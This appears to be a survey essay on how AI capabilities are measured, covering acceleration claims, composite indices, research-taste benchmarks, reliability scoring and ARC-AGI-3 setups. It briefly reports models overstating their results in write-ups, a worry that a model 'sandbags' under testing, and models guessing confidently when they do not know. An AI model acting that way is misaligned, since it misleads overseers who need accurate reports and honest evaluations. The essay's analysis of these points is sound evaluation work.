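The last row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is obvious once the graph includes internal models. He grants that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because the effect of a steeper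 slope grows over time, unlike that of a one-off jump.

METR offers two explanations for why the ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. He argues that the first speed-up came from OpenAI, whose pace of progress roughly doubled. OpenAI took the lead, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If each company doubled its pace once, the second doubling could simply be Anthropic benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) later than OpenAI did. METR's comparison period would then be one when Anthropic was still progressing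 slowly, although the industry's leading edge had already sped up.

This is a plausible account of the timing, and the index can't rule it out because it measures only when scores rose, not why. METR's researchers had other evidence about causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's account of at least the start of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

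Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

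A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because an index can rise steadily while AI does more and more of the work if gains from other sources are getting harder to find. The situation may also have changed between the October report and his interview.

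### What an acceleration claim assumes

A ratio of 1.9 is meaningful only on an interval scale, since a different scale could make it larger or smaller. Epoch AI calls its scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the logistic formula, equal steps have equal effects on the odds of success for a given benchmark, but they may not be equal steps in what people mean by capability.

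The choice of curve also affects how analysts connect an old test with its replacement. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six systems that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It fits a line to the pairs of scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every system's score by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale, 1.31 on raw percentages, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The scale the analyst chooses beforehand therefore determines whether the new test appears uniformly harder or appears to widen the gaps between systems. Costa also estimates that he would have needed about 23 systems, rather than six, to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift on the logistic scale.

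A change in the mix of tests can make a capability score rise faster even when the underlying abilities are improving at the same rate as before. For example, suppose an index behaves like a weighted average of two scores that both start at 100. Models gain 20 points a year on tasks with checkable answers and 10 points a year on everything else. With an even mix, the index reaches 115 after one year and 130 after two. But if four fifths of the tests in the second year are checkable, it reaches 136. The second year's gain is then 21 points instead of 15, an apparent speed-up of 40%.

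Fitting all the years together reduces this risk because old and new benchmarks share one scale. It doesn't remove the risk, because a scale with one ability can't represent two abilities growing at different rates. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and would like more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic also concerned tasks with clear answers.

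Outsiders usually can't check the mix of benchmarks in a company's internal index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies. A company's graph would help far more with that if the company also listed the benchmarks behind each point and the results for each kind of task.

### What one number leaves out

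Epoch AI acknowledges that a model can be outstanding in its own field and still get a low ECI. For example, a program that predicts protein structures better than anyone would not score higher for it unless the index included tests of protein structure. This is reasonable for a measure of general capability, but it means the ECI doesn't measure peak ability in any particular field.

Less extreme specialisation shows up as errors when a model's single capability score is used to predict its benchmark results. Ho and colleagues made these predictions and compared them with the actual results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies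 were optimising for different things. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which capture some of these differences.

The index also favours skills that are easy to test. Every benchmark has to produce a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out WebDev Arena, which ranks models through head-to-head comparisons. Exams and programming problems fit this format much more easily than managing a project or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. Some of the tests that do fit have other problems. In October, Mantell and Stewart announced four new verdicts from Epoch AI's benchmark reviews, three of which were "Flawed".

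Developers can make this worse by training for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do so more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes those models look closer to the best commercial ones than they are.

### A portfolio instead of one score

From a review of 56 sources, Costa proposes a portfolio of 16 kinds of measurement, each with a stated purpose. They include how performance changes with the computing budget, how reliably a system repeats a success, what users prefer, how a system performs in field experiments, and whether past forecasts came true. He argues against averaging them into an "AGI score" because they have different weaknesses. User preferences, for example, have a long public record but depend heavily on who the users are and what they ask. Field experiments show real effects, but those effects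 are hard to attribute to one model.

He also audited the public evidence on 62 systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which makes it hard to say how compute affects time horizon. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. These measurements are useful, but any systematic error in METR's tasks would affect all of them. One of his proposed remedies is for researchers to test a fixed panel of open models repeatedly, so that every new benchmark has a reliable link to the old ones. This would also help composite indices.

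The portfolio better reflects how varied capability is, but it provides no way to reach an overall conclusion when the measures disagree. Someone deciding whether AI progress is speeding up would still need to weigh 16 trends against one another, and would probably end up combining them into an index.

Ho and colleagues defend their single capability score by showing that it predicts METR's time horizon. They fitted a line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variation (R²), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. Some of this fit is expected, because both measures rise from year to year, and any two rising trends will correlate. A stricter test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month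 has the longest time horizon.

Their forecast provides another check. In late 2025 they estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Adding a year of growth to GPT-5's score and converting the result with their formula gives a time horizon of about 23 hours for late 2026, or between 16 and 36 hours across the interval. The best models now have horizons of about a working week on METR's new tasks, which is slightly above the top of that range and less than one doubling from the central figure, even though METR has changed its task suite since the forecast. This is a good result for an extrapolation based on one number per model, and a moderate acceleration would produce an underestimate like this one.

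The index is much less useful for choosing between the leading models at a given time. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, the top ten were all within about 0.2 units of one another, which is about 5 points on the ECI's scale, or between four and five months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro's published interval was 7 points wide, so two models 5 points apart could easily be equally capable. A buyer would learn more from testing both on a sample of the intended work.

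## Testing where no answer key exists

Exams, timed tasks and the indices that combine them depend on an examiner who knows what counts as a right answer. This limits how well they can measure peak ability, because nobody can write an answer key for a question nobody has been able to answer. They also leave out a lot of ordinary work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good even after seeing it.

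### Unsolved problems

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection from the FrontierMath exam, consists of unsolved problems of this kind. Each has a verifier, a computer program that can test any proposed solution. One problem asks for a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23, an algebraic structure with 10,200,960 elements.

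Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the test as it was at its July launch. Each model gets four attempts at each problem, can search the web and run code, and may produce up to a million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Epoch AI records a success on the problem's page when the verifier accepts a solution, but adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Mathematicians also helped sort the problems into tiers of significance. Thomas Bloom, a member of the Epoch AI editorial board, says that all the problems are reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians. He thinks no one can realistically ask for more, because mathematicians' tastes differ so much.

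In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The other result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The conjecture held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, a second set of polynomials can undo the map. By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample in three dimensions. A computer can check it by expanding the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026),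 the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

Epoch AI calls results like the unit distance one an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. A single success raises the measured peak, and later failures don't lower it, but that success is much weaker evidence of how the system would do on the next problem. Suppose a company tries its model on 300 open problems, and the model has a 1% chance of solving each one. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 95% chance of solving at least one. If the company announces only the successes, outsiders can't tell this model from one that solves most of the problems it tries.

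The choice of problems matters too. A problem may have stayed open for decades because many strong mathematicians failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone tried. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot version, gives this uncertainty as one reason why earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems were difficult to interpret. If people suggested the approach, picked the one promising output out of a thousand, or repaired the proof, the result shows what they and the system can do together.

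Because the list of problems is fixed and the system gets four attempts at each, we know how many problems it tried and who did the work. Failures are still hard to interpret. An object with the required properties may not exist, and if it does, nobody knows how hard it is to find until someone succeeds. Each problem can also show a new ability only once, since later models may learn the published solution. Companies can buy access to the verifiers, although Epoch AI says only OpenAI has. If a company uses one to check unlimited attempts, its results aren't comparable to those from Epoch AI's test.

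### Elo ratings

Another way to do without an answer key is to have systems compete. The Elo system from chess gives each player a rating R and predicts the score of player A against player B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. After each game, A's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where K sets how far a single game can move a rating. If A is rated 1500 and B is rated 1400, A's expected score is 0.64. With K set at 32, A gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Over many games, the ratings settle near the values that best predict the results.

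The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% whether the players are two beginners or two programs far better than any human. If every system improved by the same amount, no rating would need to change. Ratings from two groups that have never played each other, even indirectly, can't be compared. But the method has no maximum score, so it keeps working after the best systems surpass every human.

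A program can tell who won a chess game but usually can't tell which of two essays or web pages is better, so leaderboards such as WebDev Arena ask people to choose. The ratings therefore measure preference. If judges choose one model's answers over another's 70% of the time because they like its style, that model will end up about 147 points ahead, even if both are right equally often. When judges can't tell which answer is correct, a model can also gain points by being confidently wrong, and this problem gets worse as models become more capable than their judges.

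The ratings also depend on what people ask for. Systems A and B from the first section had the same average over five tasks, but A was very good at three and poor at two. Suppose a system wins when it succeeds and the other fails, and everything else is a draw. If people ask for the five tasks equally often, the two systems get the same rating. If people ask only for A's three good tasks, A's expected score is 65%, which puts it 109 points ahead. Ratings also can't represent a cycle in which one system usually beats a second, the second usually beats a third, and the third usually beats the first. If the margins are equal, all three get the same rating.

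A test can also ask models to choose between two pieces of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, they estimated that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and is only just distinguishable from guessing.

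The researchers who supplied the answers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no such opportunity, and that the researchers' agreement exceeded chance only after those discussions. The person who replied accepted both points but said that varying how long a model reasons is a more principled way to give it time to reconsider. The objection affects the comparison with people more than the models' own scores. If experts agree only after discussion, the benchmark partly measures whether a model can predict the outcome of that discussion.

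### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI systems with experts at designing experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Nobody knows the best possible result on any of them, but a program can score any result a person or model produces.

The system under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The system then designs the next experiment. Each run gets 120 hours overall and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline.

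They measured how efficiently each side used the chip:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Both times are for reaching the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model needs 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reaches after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

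Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, since a model's multipliers on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier, which reflects how fast they reach a given level of quality, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

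These tasks also gave prompt, reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the intermediate scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also makes the models look worse than they should, because the experts' results came from the easier version. The models usually responded by building their own tests, but those built by Opus 4.5 often predicted the real score poorly.

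The best experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and they later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. The models mostly didn't do this, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

TasteVal also tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, a method that works in any field where someone eventually measures the outcome. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess that repeats the last score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

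### Inventing methods and finishing research

None of the 540 model submissions to TasteVal that were classified had a truly new component. Most of the better runs combined published methods. The human experts' submissions had no truly new components either.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

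The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had models improve a training process without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a larger part of the research process. They gave agents two questions from unpublished research and had the original authors judge the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A different model running in different software failed in similar ways. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome.

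Two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may favour answers that resemble their own. But they are also unusually well placed to notice when a polished paper has missed the point. The method would be more informative if they also graded other researchers' attempts at the same questions, since they might reject many of those too.

### METR's judgement tasks

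Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks to METR's suite in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation designs had improved, however. METR rated those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than METR's own research would require. Faisal notes that METR acknowledges having few judgement tasks, so it can't easily predict how fast models will improve at them.

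Comparing this year's rating with last year's is also valid only if the judges' standards haven't changed. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As they became more familiar with AI and more willing to recognise its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what to look for or unfairly changed their criteria. Either way, ratings could stay flat even if the models improved. Judges can guard against this by regrading old answers alongside new ones without knowing which model wrote them.

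### Why these results point different ways

Opus 5.5 more than doubled the experts' efficiency on TasteVal, while in other tests of research, AI fell far short of people. Some of the difference is because Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested older models. But Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model that scored 2% in Epoch AI's test, had a TasteVal multiplier of about 1.7, though its interval was 0.76 to 3.81.

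A bigger difference is the choice of human comparison. TasteVal compared each model with a few experts who had the same 40 hours of computing. Epoch AI compared its models with a method chosen because it had worked. Many researchers look for better training methods and most don't find one, so a typical expert with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of that method's gain. A model could therefore beat several good researchers given the same computing time and still fall far short of the field's recent successes.

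The tests also reward different things. A TasteVal score rises with every small improvement, so a model can do well by making many ordinary adjustments. The authors in the shadow evaluations had to accept or reject a whole piece of research, and one bad decision about what to study or what the results meant could be enough to get it rejected. TasteVal supplied the problem and the measure of success, two of the things researchers often find hardest to get right.

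### Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over

The main reason to doubt that progress in mathematics and coding carries over to tasks without an answer key is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. Success is easy to check in much of mathematics and coding, but a good choice of research direction may take years to recognise. Passing an automatic check also doesn't guarantee good work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, cites METR's finding that software projects would not accept many of the AI-written changes that passed a programming benchmark's tests.

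The evidence from companies' own records is mixed. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates for tasks of two lengths.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

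Applying METR's curve to these rates gives rough time horizons, if the logarithmic midpoint of each band represents the whole band. The task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. Agents are therefore much less able on real research tasks than on METR's suite, where the best horizons are about a working week, but they are improving at a fairly similar rate.

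The results are worse for anyone who needs reliability, because the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of only about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is little improvement. These figures are less certain because they fall well outside the two bands, but 16 minutes matches Naam's figure from OpenAI's data. He found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap had been widening.

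Whether answers can be checked may not explain all of that gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can test much of that code for speed and correct output, so writing it should have been one of the easier kinds of work if checking were the main factor. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

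*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another LessWrong post, had GPT-5.4 rate the tasks in METR's earlier suite on various properties, then tested which properties predicted how hard the tasks were for AI. Almost none were statistically significant predictors. This is some evidence against the idea that a simple property, such as being easy to check, explains where AI does well. But the suite contained only tasks that a program can score, so the analysis couldn't compare them with tasks that no program can score.

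People who expect progress on checkable work to carry over to work that needs judgement can also point to the overall pace of AI research. If progress didn't carry over, research might stall at the steps that need judgement. Mowshowitz summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. People may also still be making the judgements themselves. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people continued to set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue. Research can speed up for some time this way even if AI gets no better at making those choices.

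Current tests may also be missing progress on uncheckable tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that ability could build up for a long time before it makes a visible difference, and then seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a useful evaluation design needs five independent parts to be right. If a model's chance of getting each part right rises from 30% to 60%, its chance of producing a useful design rises only from 0.2% to 8%, and a test with ten designs might well find no useful ones at either level. A further rise to 90% per part would make 59% of the designs useful.

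That argument could be used to explain away almost any lack of visible progress, so it needs a test that gives partial credit. Judges could grade each part of a design separately, such as whether its question is worthwhile and whether its scoring would work. If those grades stayed flat while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, hidden progress would be a much less plausible explanation.

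## How attempts, computing effort and test setup change the score

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one test setup and 100% in another. Any score also depends on how many attempts a system gets and how much computing it can use. The conditions that reveal the hardest task a system can do are often unsuitable for testing its reliability.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. Over k attempts,

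chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

The first formula finds the chance of at least one success by subtracting the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, from 1. With p = 0.7 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and the chance of five successes is 0.7^5, or 16.8%.

The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds measures peak ability. If a program can check proofs, a mathematician needs only one correct proof out of five. Someone who leaves a system to run unsupervised every night needs every run to succeed, which is very demanding. A 99% chance of 100 correct runs in a row requires a success rate of about 99.99% on each run, whereas even the stricter of METR's time horizons, set at 80% success, allows one failure in five.

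METR's repeated runs showed that a system that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so real attempts usually aren't independent. The three imaginary systems below all succeed on 70% of their attempts overall and get five attempts at each task.

| System | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Certain success on half the tasks, 40% chance on the rest | 96.1% | 50.5% |
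| Certain success on 70% of tasks, no chance on the rest | 70% | 70% |

Using an average success rate in the formulas therefore tends to overstate how much retries help and understate how often a system succeeds on every attempt. Evaluators have to run each task several times to measure these errors.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. The Google researchers who wrote them kept a question only if some leading model had got it wrong at least once, and a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original.

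Each of 18 models attempted every question six times. The researchers estimated the chance of four successes in a row as the share of possible sets of four attempts with no failure. A model that fails one of its six attempts has a success rate of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets exclude the failure, so its estimated chance of four successes in a row is 33%. The main measure multiplies these scores across a family of questions to estimate the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

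| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Small gaps between models on one try also became large under stricter scoring. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

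GPT-6.2 Astra's results are close to the last row of the previous table. The first three figures in its own row are nearly identical because it fails the same few questions repeatedly, so asking it a second time hardly helps. If it instead had the same 97.8% chance of answering every question correctly, it would get all four attempts right 91.5% of the time and would almost never fail all four. The other models were less consistent. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions with mixed results.

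About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People found the visual questions easiest and made the most mistakes on mathematics and rule-following, where the models did best. Across narrower categories, human and model scores were negatively correlated.

The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models complete everyday tasks. It also doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people. On the original questions, individual people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, below all five models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people could be right 16 times in a row, but someone with a 90.8% success rate would manage it only 21% of the time if their errors were independent. The models' errors are still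 harder to plan around, because users don't expect a system that can prove theorems to make mistakes when counting mugs.

### Guessing when it doesn't know

A very consistent system can still be undependable if it guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with its AA-Omniscience test. In the company's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, guessed on 59% of such questions. In late October, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

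An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from blanks. Suppose two systems each know 60 of 100 facts. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40, the second on 4%, and both leave the rest blank. Both score 60%, but about 28% of the first system's answers are false, compared with under 3% of the second's. Most exams encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. If a wrong answer lost one mark, a guess would be worth making only when it had a better than even chance of being right.

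### Computing effort

Users can usually choose how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers, often on a scale from "low" to "max". On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning at its lowest tested setting and 204 at its highest. The chance of at least one success in four attempts was 97.9% at both settings, but the chance of 16 successes in a row rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. On easy tasks like these, the extra reasoning made the model more reliable without improving its best performance.

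Extra computing effort helps much more on some tasks than on others. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its chance of getting 16 correct answers in a row rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. More reasoning can help a model correct a calculation error, but it seems to help little when the model has misread the picture.

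The effort setting can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but ties with its main rivals at 62 points one setting lower. OpenAI's own graphs mostly show its models reaching a given score far more cheaply than Anthropic's, although the two companies' best scores are similar. Which model is better then depends on how much the user is willing to pay.

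More reasoning doesn't always make a test more expensive. With the standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning off, and the run cost $49,791. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% for $26,098, probably because it wasted fewer moves. The score didn't rise steadily with effort, since it was only 17.5% at low effort.

### Two setups for the same games

ARC Prize runs the games with two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features from the developer that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

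The dispute over which is fairer began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Engineers at OpenAI found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

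Since then, both setups have produced much higher scores.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures come from Faisal and ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't list the setup. That score is so far above the model's standard score that the setup must have been adapted.

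ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's published results by saying that leaving out company-specific settings ensures a fair comparison. But a shared interface can still suit some models better than others, especially if one company trains its models to rely on reasoning that the interface discards.

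OpenAI justifies the adapted setup by saying that it matches how the company trains its models and how people use them in its products. The comparison with people also supports the setup, because ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

The adapted score is better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn and win these games, because the adapter preserves the model's own thinking and contains no advice about the games. The standard score more narrowly measures how well a model plays when it has only its own notes. It is still useful, particularly now that the adapted scores in the table are all within 2.5 points of one another and barely separate the models.

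A model's own capability is harder to identify when people build ideas about the task into the software around it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way without any change to the model itself, so some of the credit belongs to the people who thought of the method. When the model scored below 80 on a game, the software also reran the game at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

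This kind of engineering can help a much smaller system score well. Frieder reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an open model running on a single graphics card. Its software saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files the model could consult later. The competition uses different games, so this score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

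### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on unfamiliar games, but the same model did far better after other people changed the software around it. A system that genuinely succeeds at a task can do it, but one that fails might still succeed with more attempts, more computing effort or different tools. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do under the best conditions.

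The number of attempts alone can change the score a lot. If a system fails a task 20 times in a row, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%. A system with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 20 about 82% of the time, yet in 500 attempts it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the ability is dangerous, an attacker may be able to make those 500 attempts. The 14% limit also applies only to the setup the evaluator used, and a better setup might raise the success rate.

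Evaluators looking for peak ability should give the system good tools, plenty of computing and many attempts. To measure dependable performance, they should instead use the setup people will have, because a record score achieved with elaborate software is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get. A system may also hold back when tested, and Mowshowitz includes this "sandbagging" among his worries about GPT-6.2 Astra.

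### Studies that test yesterday's models

Academic studies often test an older or cheaper model with few tools, rather than trying to measure peak ability, and then draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Where they could, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the best public model available at the time of the test.

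The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. On the first ARC-AGI test, 10 points can triple a model's expected score. Part of the gap comes from testing older models and part from testing cheaper versions, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave test dates, and the audit had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from unusually careful researchers, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the lag. Either way, the typical study tested a model weaker than the best of its time.

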